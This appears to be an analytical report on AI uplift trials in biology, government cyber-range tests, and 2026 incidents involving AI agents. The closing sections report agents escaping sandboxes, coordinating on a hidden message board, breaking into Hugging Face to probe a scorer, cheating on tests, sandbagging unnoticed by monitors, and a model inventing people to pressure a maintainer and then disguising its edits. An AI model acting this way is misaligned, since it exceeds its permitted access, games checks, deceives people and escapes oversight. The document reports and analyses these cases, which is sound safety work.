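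Anthropic's risk analysis treated uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable, and 5 times or more as a significant extra risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That caution is justified because, with such small groups, the true uplift could plausibly be above 2.8 times. If "± 13 points" describes the spread among nine people in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.6. If it describes the uncertainty of each average, the interval is far wider.

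This trial could not have reached the upper line, a ratio of 5. The control group scored 25%, so even a group with perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high. An uplift ratio is therefore a poor way to detect danger when the control group does moderately well.

AISI ran a comparable experiment in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus. People with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with people who had only the internet. The interval is well above 1, so the uplift was almost certainly real. Its practical size is harder to judge, because an odds ratio of 4.7 could mean that the success rate rose from 1% to 4.5% or from 30% to 67%.

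Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, tested a broader range of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered many written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 with science and programming skills were split between the two conditions and usually did one long task each. Overall, using the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4-fold.

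On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%. However, the result comes from a small number of novices, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On most of the tests, the models alone scored higher than novices using them. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that people weren't making full use of the models. If so, uplift could grow as users become more skilled, even if the models stayed the same.

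One task, a long virology problem, showed no uplift. People with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to find the right source, the step where models help most. If they are right, some of the uplift in planning trials comes from faster searching, and that part would be small for anyone who already knew where to look. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable than the others.

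OpenAI's evidence on whether ChatGPT agent helps novices was indirect. The biology tests it listed for the product included no trial with a control group. OpenAI asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version without safeguards and judge how much it would help different kinds of people. It had run a controlled trial on GPT-4 in early 2024, with 50 biology experts and 50 students, and found gains too small to be statistically significant. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July 2025 comparison of seven leading developers, nevertheless credited only Anthropic with having reported such a trial.

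The experts expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields to gain most, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement. They thought an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills, and that a resourceful, persistent novice was the greater danger. The system also gave wrong details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. These are informed opinions about uplift, not measurements, but they are useful because they consider people with some training, whom a trial with complete novices leaves out.

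Anthropic has since run trials with trained people. In 2026, it recruited 33 biologists with PhD-level training for its Claude Mythos Preview trial. On a scale from 0 to 1, those with a model averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The gap was statistically significant, but even the best plan was not fully viable. Models were clearly still helping a year after Opus 4, and the people they helped started from a much higher level, though the trial involved only writing.

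### Laboratory trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an early hands-on trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten novices tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, some with ChatGPT and some without. The trial found no significant difference, but with ten people it could have detected only a very large effect.

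Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and a fully equipped laboratory, but were taught only safety and the basics of using a language model. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

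The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Neither this measure nor any single task showed a significant difference between the groups. The difference in growing cells was close to significant, with 68.8% of the group with models succeeding against 55.3% of the internet-only group, and it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The group with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

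The evidence that the models helped was stronger for partial progress. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models had completed the step. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing that few people had finished. The estimated uplift for a typical task was about 1.4 times, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85% chance that the effect was positive. The models probably helped a little, mostly by getting people started.

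AISI reported more success in its internal laboratory studies. It said novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Its report gave no figures for this, and the link could arise because keen participants both ask more questions and work harder. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link in the cell task and did not find it.

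### Why a null result does not establish safety

The main result of the Active Site trial looks reassuring, since slightly fewer people succeeded with a model than without one. The uncertainty around it is easy to work out by hand:

1. The success rates were 4 ÷ 77 = 5.2% with a model and 5 ÷ 76 = 6.6% without.
2. The uplift ratio is 5.2 ÷ 6.6 = 0.79.
3. For a ratio like this, the standard error of its natural logarithm is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), which comes to 0.65.
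4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or 1.28 on the logarithmic scale. That corresponds to dividing and multiplying the ratio by about 3.6.
5. The interval therefore runs from 0.22 to 2.8.

Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting novices' chances of success by three quarters to models raising them from 6.6% to about 17%. Almost all of the standard error comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, the reciprocals of the numbers of successes. Only nine of the 153 participants finished, so the trial provides about as much information on this question as nine events can.

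The organisers assumed that 18.8% of participants would finish with the internet and 40.4% with a model. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the effect. Far fewer people finished, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%, researchers would need about 250 people in each group.

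The trial is good evidence that models in mid-2025 did not give novices a huge uplift, though it does little to rule out a moderate one. If the models had made novices five or ten times as likely to finish, as some of the more alarming predictions at the time implied, the trial would almost certainly have shown it.

A moderate uplift could still be serious, because the harm depends on how many people try as well as on how often each succeeds. Even in the control group, one in fifteen people with almost no experience completed all three tasks using only the internet. However, they had suitable materials available and did the tasks separately, so none of them had carried out a whole project.

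### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

People who think the danger is already serious point to the written results. Specialist knowledge used to be one of the main barriers to biological weapons, but novices with models can now outscore experts on a hard virology test, and models write protocols that work in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers and governments must either show that models don't make dangerous biology much easier or put far stronger safeguards in place before wide release. In their study, about 90% of the people with models gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

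Sceptics answer that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn only by doing, and that a model cannot pass this on in text. The Active Site trial gives them some support. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because they could watch somebody do the work. Those with models also found them less helpful as the weeks passed. The materials would remain an obstacle even for somebody with perfect technique.

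The disagreement depends largely on why the novices in the Active Site trial failed. If they lacked manual skill, better models will help only slowly, but if the models gave them bad advice, the barrier will fall as the models improve. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published in November, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them. A 2026 model recommended the right ones.

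The results for individual tasks in the original trial also fit this explanation. The organisers had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of those with only the internet managed it. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, where they had to choose the right components before starting any physical work. Most people failed at this task, and newer models give better advice on it. The null result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. It doesn't follow that such a novice would succeed, because Rodriguez and colleagues compared the quality of advice and did not run another laboratory trial.

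Neither laboratory trial tested whether novices could obtain the materials. Companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether its models could design an order that would both evade this screening and work, and none could do both. Two months later SecureBio found ChatGPT agent "partially successful" at the related task of getting round an established control on obtaining a pathogen. An attacker's access to materials therefore depends partly on how well DNA companies screen orders, which governments can regulate without regulating AI.

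A repeat of the Active Site trial with current models would do most to settle the argument, provided it had several hundred participants or tasks that more of them could finish. If the upper end of its interval for the uplift ratio fell below about 1.5, sceptics would have a strong case that a lack of practical skill still holds novices back. If the lower end were above 2, it would be hard to keep calling the classification of these models merely precautionary. The organisers should train participants properly in using the models, since 40% of the participants given models in 2025 never uploaded a photograph. They should also include a group with some laboratory experience, the people OpenAI's experts expected to gain most from a model. Active Site took six months to publish after its last session, and OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running, so a government that waits for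 laboratory proof about the newest models will only have results for older ones.

### Agents and specialised biological tools

Besides chatbots, biologists use specialised AI tools that predict the structure of a protein or design a new molecule. Mostly experts have used these tools, but AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, could change that. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects agents to coordinate several such tools across a whole project, from planning to laboratory automation, and warns that this could make dangerous abilities more accessible or more sophisticated. When SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a protein design tool in July 2025, the agent failed to install or run it, wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results.

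Managed access is one way to keep the most dangerous tools from attackers. The developer keeps the tool private and lets only approved people use it, but may still publish a scientific paper on how it works. Managed access then protects the public only if outsiders can't rebuild the tool from the paper. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), published in October, introduces a test in which AISI and SecureBio give leading coding agents limited information about a published tool and measure how well they can re-create it. AISI expects agents to get better at this as their coding and research skills improve.

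If agents can do this reliably, developers who want to restrict a tool will have to withhold details of its method and training data as well as the tool itself. Other scientists would then find it harder to check the work or build on it. The companies that make coding agents would also have to help prevent misuse, by detecting when an apparently ordinary programming task is an attempt to rebuild a restricted tool. Developers can instead leave dangerous data out of a tool's training, though it is unclear how well that works. Managed access would still slow down anyone who lacks a capable agent, the necessary data or the computing power to train a model. A rebuilt tool is also of little use to someone who can't judge its output, so for now rebuilding probably helps trained biologists more than the novices in the trials.

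## Government and independent tests of AI hacking ability

Outsiders can measure hacking more directly than biological misuse, because they can build a computer network, let a model attack it and see whether the attack works. Government bodies in the United Kingdom (AISI) and the United States (CAISI) run such tests, as do private firms such as Irregular. In April 2026 the best model could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network. By November two models took over a much better defended network in every completed run, though under conditions that favoured the attacker.

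### How government testers get access to models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023 and had studied more than 30 by the end of 2025. AISI depends on developers' cooperation. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and has since made agreements with Google DeepMind and, in May 2026, with Microsoft. Developers often give it a model shortly before release. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, explains that testers may then have only a short time to study the model. That is partly why AISI invested early in automated tests.

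As a trusted testing partner, AISI can switch off the filters that developers usually build into released models and test what the models can do without them. Its hacking results therefore concern the first condition for an unrepairable failure, that a model has the dangerous ability. They don't measure whether anyone can use that ability, which is the second condition, because a member of the public would still have to get past the safeguards.

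CAISI is the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But most of the published government results on attacks against whole networks come from AISI.

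Voluntary access lets the developer set the timetable. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model around the middle of the month, and AISI published its findings on 1 December. AISI may well have shared its findings with OpenAI before the launch, but the public had to wait until about two weeks after the launch for the government's assessment.

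### From single puzzles to whole networks

The traditional test of hacking skill is a capture-the-flag challenge. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a security flaw, and anyone who produces the text must have exploited the flaw. A computer can mark the answer, so testers can run hundreds of these challenges on every new model. AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert. Gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks in spring 2026, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4.

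Real attackers break into one machine, explore the network, steal passwords or keys, and use them to move between machines until they reach their target. A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can watch someone attempt all of these steps, rather than solve a single puzzle. SpecterOps (2026), the security company that helps AISI build its ranges, says they require long-term reasoning, chained attacks and movement between machines. The company sells ranges, but it is right about how they differ from single puzzles.

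A model can be good at puzzles and bad at ranges because a range requires it to complete many steps in a row. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model has a 95% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all 32 is 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19%. If its chance at each step rises to 99%, its chance of finishing rises to 72%. Models can often retry a failed step or find a way round it, so their real chances are higher than this calculation suggests. Still, a modest improvement in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing, so we should expect results on ranges to jump even when the underlying skills improve smoothly.

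### How fast the length of cyber tasks is doubling

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of models released between 2022 and October 2025. It was the institute's first public assessment of how AI abilities are changing, and it covers hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomy, safeguards and effects on society. AISI meant it to show broad trends and warned readers not to treat it as a forecast.

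Models improved rapidly in every field AISI tested. In early 2024 they completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need less than a year's experience. By late 2025 they completed 50%. That year AISI tested the first model that could complete some expert-level tasks, which usually need more than ten years' experience. On ordinary software tasks that would take a person an hour, success rates rose from almost zero in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025. On simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI had seen no model attempt this spontaneously.

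To put such progress on a single scale, AISI borrowed a method from METR, the nonprofit that also reviewed Anthropic's risk report. It measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete:

1. Experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled person.
2. Testers run the model on each task several times, usually ten at AISI, and record how often it succeeds.
3. They work out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds at most ten-minute tasks and few three-hour ones, the answer lies somewhere in between.
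4. They repeat this for models released over several years and find how many months it takes for the length to double.

AISI estimated from the whole series of models that the length of tasks they could manage doubled roughly every eight months. It called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time may have been shorter. The doubling time between any two models is the number of months between them divided by the number of doublings, log₂(later length ÷ earlier length). AISI reports that models could manage only tasks of under ten minutes in early 2023, but tasks of more than an hour about 30 months later. The doubling time calculated from these figures is sensitive to the starting length. A rise from exactly ten minutes to exactly an hour would be 2.6 doublings, which gives a doubling time of nearly 12 months. If the first models managed only five-minute tasks, the rise would be 3.6 doublings,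 and the doubling time would be about 8.4 months.

The estimate was out of date within half a year. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of tasks models could complete had been doubling "every few months", that the doubling was getting faster, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. The difference matters to anyone planning a rule, because after a year models can complete tasks 2.8 times as long if the doubling time is eight months, and eight times as long if it is four months.

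These figures are limited because the human times are expert estimates and AISI calls the set of tasks narrow. A 50% success rate would also be useless to an employer who needed reliable work. That unreliability is less reassuring to a defender, because an attacker who makes four independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

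In early 2026 AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15.6 steps on average, with 11 in its worst run and 22 in its best. In April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

AISI concluded from this that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, once someone had given it access to the network. It added that its ranges lacked some of the security features that companies commonly use, so real networks are harder targets. According to The Decoder, AISI planned to test later models on hardened networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

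Sceptics thought even the limited conclusion overstated the result. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, pointed out that Mythos Preview failed to finish in 70% of its attempts. He estimated that each success cost about $2,900 to $3,500, including the failed runs. A human expert could reliably complete the same range in 14 hours for $1,750 to $2,625. He concluded that an experienced person was still cheaper and at least as quick. That was a fair point on the April figures, but an attacker who can't hire an expert, or who wants a hundred at once, might still prefer the model.

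GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete The Last Ones. gentic.news reports two successes in ten attempts, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports three. The same article reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts. The improvement from three to six could be luck, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

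The newer version's other result is more persuasive. The model completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. The April version had got stuck on the ordinary computers between it and the industrial equipment, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, took five months to design, build and secure. Each earlier range contained a weak path that the builders had included for models to find, but Zero Energy has none. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as "threat-modelled", meaning the designers worked out how an attacker might proceed and planned the defences accordingly. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre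 (NCSC) reviewed the design.

The model therefore had to find a way in that nobody had prepared. This removes the objection to the April result that a network with a deliberate vulnerability is easier to break into than a real one.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

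| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company network) | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
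| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in a row are much firmer evidence than three in ten. If GPT-6.2 Astra had only a 78% chance of succeeding on each run, it would succeed 12 times in a row about once in 20 tries, so its true success rate on this network is probably higher than 78%. But all the runs attacked the same network, Zero Energy. They show that the models can beat it reliably, but more runs would not show how many other networks the models could beat.

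GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship until September, failed every attempt, so models went from no successes to complete success in a single generation. Its failures also suggest that AISI's range was not easy.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in model usage. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These figures overturn Bowley's comparison, at least on price. By his rough estimate, a success on the weak network cost about $3,000 in April. Seven months later, a success on the strong network typically cost less than $170.

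How the models worked may matter as much as the price. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. Known tools fail once defenders have closed every known hole, but an attacker who experiments can still find a weakness the defenders overlooked. Zero Energy must have had a weakness of this kind.

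Four features of the test made the attack easier than a real one:

- The models' cyber safeguards were off. The public versions of these models would refuse much of this work.
- No defenders were responding. In a company with a staffed security team, somebody might notice an intruder during the 15 hours that a typical attack took, and cut off its access.
- The network was small. Large companies have more machines to search and more records to mislead an attacker, although they also have more places where somebody has made a mistake.
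- An error in the setup gave the models internal access. The runs are therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they could have got in from outside.

The lack of a response is probably the most important of these for a large organisation. A small firm with nobody watching its network overnight is closer to the test conditions, and an attacker's main remaining obstacles there are the safeguards on the models and the initial break-in.

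Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The two Astra models beat it the first time AISI tested them. This is a problem for any government that wants to base rules on test results. If a range takes five months to build and models' abilities double every few months, a range designed to challenge today's best model may be too easy by the time it is ready. Testers have to design for models well beyond today's without knowing how capable those models will be.

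So far AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the result is evidence about that company's two best models, not about frontier models in general. AISI expects to test other developers' models on the range.

### Whether AISI, Irregular and OpenAI disagree

In September Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. Because both organisations tested the same model, progress between September and December can't explain the difference. OpenAI has placed both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical, its upper danger level.

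Most of it comes from what each tester attacked. Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, gives a model real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws, and a goal that testers can check, such as running a command on the machine. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. From Sol to Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on challenges labelled Easy, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard. Neither model solved any labelled Elite. The labels are Irregular's predictions of difficulty and are only a rough guide, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

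To break into a well-made product, an attacker usually needs a flaw that its makers and many other experts have missed. A company network offers more ways in because it joins many products, with accounts, permissions and settings that people configure, and the attacker needs only one path through it. A network can follow good practice throughout and still contain such a path, because each setting looks harmless alone. So a model may defeat a hardened network without being able to defeat the most hardened product in it.

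Irregular's results on whole attacks agree with AISI's. In CyScenarioBench, its set of ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed nine of the ten at least once. On short tasks in simulated network attacks, it succeeded every time. It barely improved at evasion, scoring 52% compared with its predecessor's 51%. If evasion here means escaping detection, the improvement AISI measured may depend partly on the lack of defenders in Zero Energy.

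Irregular's results and OpenAI's seem to differ on one point, how far the model can get in attacking a browser. In Irregular's test, the model found an unknown flaw in the part of a common browser that runs websites' code, and used it to run commands of its own. But Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the layer that keeps such code away from the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get out. OpenAI's experts reported a complete attack on a hardened browser. They may have used a different browser, allowed more time or steered the model towards promising ideas. Neither company has published enough detail to explain the difference.

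Irregular also found flaws in widely used products. One, in the latest version of a database system, would let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it and read its data. Another let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages that it only had permission to read. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the people responsible for the products. An attacker with these abilities could do a great deal of damage without defeating a fully hardened target.

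OpenAI's designation and Irregular's findings can both be right, because a model has to meet only one of two criteria to be rated Critical. The model's failures on Irregular's hardest challenges are evidence that it doesn't meet the first criterion, finding unknown flaws in many hardened systems. Zero Energy is evidence that it meets the second, carrying out whole attacks, which OpenAI had published no direct test of when it released GPT-6 Astra. AISI believes its results support the Critical rating for both models.

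The rating therefore had better support in December than in September. That support would be stronger if a model had succeeded against an actively defended network, since a power company or bank that counts as a hardened target has people watching its systems. The three assessments mostly measure different things. Together they describe a model that can take over a well-built network when no one intervenes and can find serious new flaws in common software, but usually fails against the strongest individual products.

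### Why a test can read too low or too high

AISI treats the Zero Energy result as a lower bound on what the models can do. One reason to agree is that the models succeeded every time, so the result doesn't show how much harder the network could have been before they failed.

Testers also hold scores down by limiting how many tokens a model can use on a long task. AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt on the ranges in April. Its performance was still improving when it reached this limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. A criminal with a few hundred dollars may stop earlier, but a government's hackers could afford to continue for much longer. AISI and Irregular found in joint work that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI later showed that raising the limits changes how fast abilities appear to grow, so the doubling times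 depend partly on the limits testers choose.

A model may also do better with a better scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and break a large task into smaller ones. AISI's Trends Report compares models in a basic scaffold with models in the best scaffolds built by outsiders. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised success on a well-known software engineering test by almost 40%. That advantage later shrank, but people keep improving scaffolds after a model's release, and testers with a few days of access before release can't anticipate those improvements.

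Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. One is contamination, where the model has already seen the answers in training. OpenAI rebuilt an exploit test from recent flaws for this reason. Contamination is unlikely to have helped much on Zero Energy, because AISI had only just finished the network and had not built in a solution that could leak. It is more likely with older capture-the-flag puzzles, because people often publish their solutions.

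Models can also cheat, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. A model cheats when it reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose of the test, for example by reading an answer that the testers left where it could find it. If nobody notices, the model gets credit for a skill it didn't use. Cheating is harder to define on a range with no planted route, where a model may take any path through the simulated network but not one through the equipment that runs the simulation. Testers have to read the records of each run to know which kind of path the model took, and these are so long that AISI has released software to help people follow them. An agent that looks for unexpected routes can also cause trouble outside the test, as AISI discovered in July when one of its own hacking tests affected real people and organisations.

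A model that recognises a test can distort the result in either direction. In April AISI reported putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed environment and trying to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that knows this much might hold back to seem less dangerous, or it might attack more freely than it would elsewhere because it believes nothing around it is real. Up to late 2025 AISI had seen models underperform on purpose only when told to. GPT-6 Astra can underperform on purpose without OpenAI's monitors noticing, so a low score from a recent model is weaker evidence of low ability than it used to be.

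Evidence that a model has an ability is easier to trust than evidence that it lacks one, so these errors don't fully cancel out in judging whether the low-stakes period is ending. Anyone who doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a network like Zero Energy would have to believe that cheating or the setup error explains all 12 successes, including those in which the model built its own tools. If it had failed, evaluators would have had to rule out half a dozen ordinary explanations, such as a small budget or a poor scaffold, before concluding that it was safe.

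### The NCSC's advice to organisations

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published the result. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, warns that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their cyber risk. It wants them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

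Connecting fewer systems to the internet makes the first break-in harder, because each connected system is a possible way in. Zero Energy is least informative about this stage because of the setup error. Fast patching matters because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. A company that installs updates once a month gives attackers weeks to exploit the flaw. That delay was less risky when an expert needed several days to turn a fix into a working attack.

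The NCSC has good reason to warn every organisation, even though the models' public versions block this kind of work. It has to plan for attackers who get round the safeguards and for rival models with weaker ones. The costs also support its decision to address small organisations as well as large ones, because many criminals who wouldn't spend two days of an expert's time attacking a local accountancy firm might spend $168.

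In April, after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI gave more conventional advice, recommending regular patching, strong access controls, secure settings and thorough logging. Zero Energy follows many of the accepted best practices in cyber defence, and the models still took it over. Those practices remain worthwhile because they stop the great majority of attackers, who don't have an unrestricted frontier model. They also appear to have defeated GPT-5.6 Sol. But organisations can no longer assume that following them will be enough if nobody is watching the network. Patching within hours will also be hard for those that most need it, such as hospitals and factories, which often have to test an update before they can safely install it.

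## Recorded break-ins by AI models and attacks by people using them

AISI built its simulated networks for models to attack, but during 2026 models also broke into the systems of real companies, and people used AI to attack governments. Nobody intends the attack when a model breaks into a company during a test, so such incidents are evidence about how well developers control their models. Attacks by criminals or spies using models are evidence about how well safeguards and ordinary defences work against people who mean harm.

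### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, in sandboxes that were meant to have no internet access. The agents had fewer safeguards than the models customers use, so that the scores would reflect the agents' full ability. They found previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandboxes shared and reached the internet through it.

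Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base. Separately, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

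OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to tasks that the agents could not solve. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were sharing an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway,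 though a few refused. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to Willison, the company's public notice of 16 July said it did not yet know which model was responsible. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models had done it. On 19 July, suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems set off an alarm. OpenAI staff linked the activity to the intrusion the next day, told Hugging Face and went public on 21 July.

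OpenAI could have caught the behaviour much earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the agents overloaded the shared service until it failed. Engineers repaired it and restarted the tests two days later, but the people in charge did not realise what the message board meant. OpenAI has since calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

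The safeguards on other models made the clean-up harder. According to TechCentral.ie, Hugging Face said it couldn't use American models to analyse the attack because that meant giving them large amounts of real attack code. Filters that block attackers can therefore also block victims trying to respond to an attack.

### The incidents at AISI, Anthropic, Meta and Google

A week after OpenAI's announcement, AISI found that one of its own tests had gone wrong. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with the developers' filters off and internet access deliberately left on so that agents could download tools. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of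 its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what Mythos 5 had left there.

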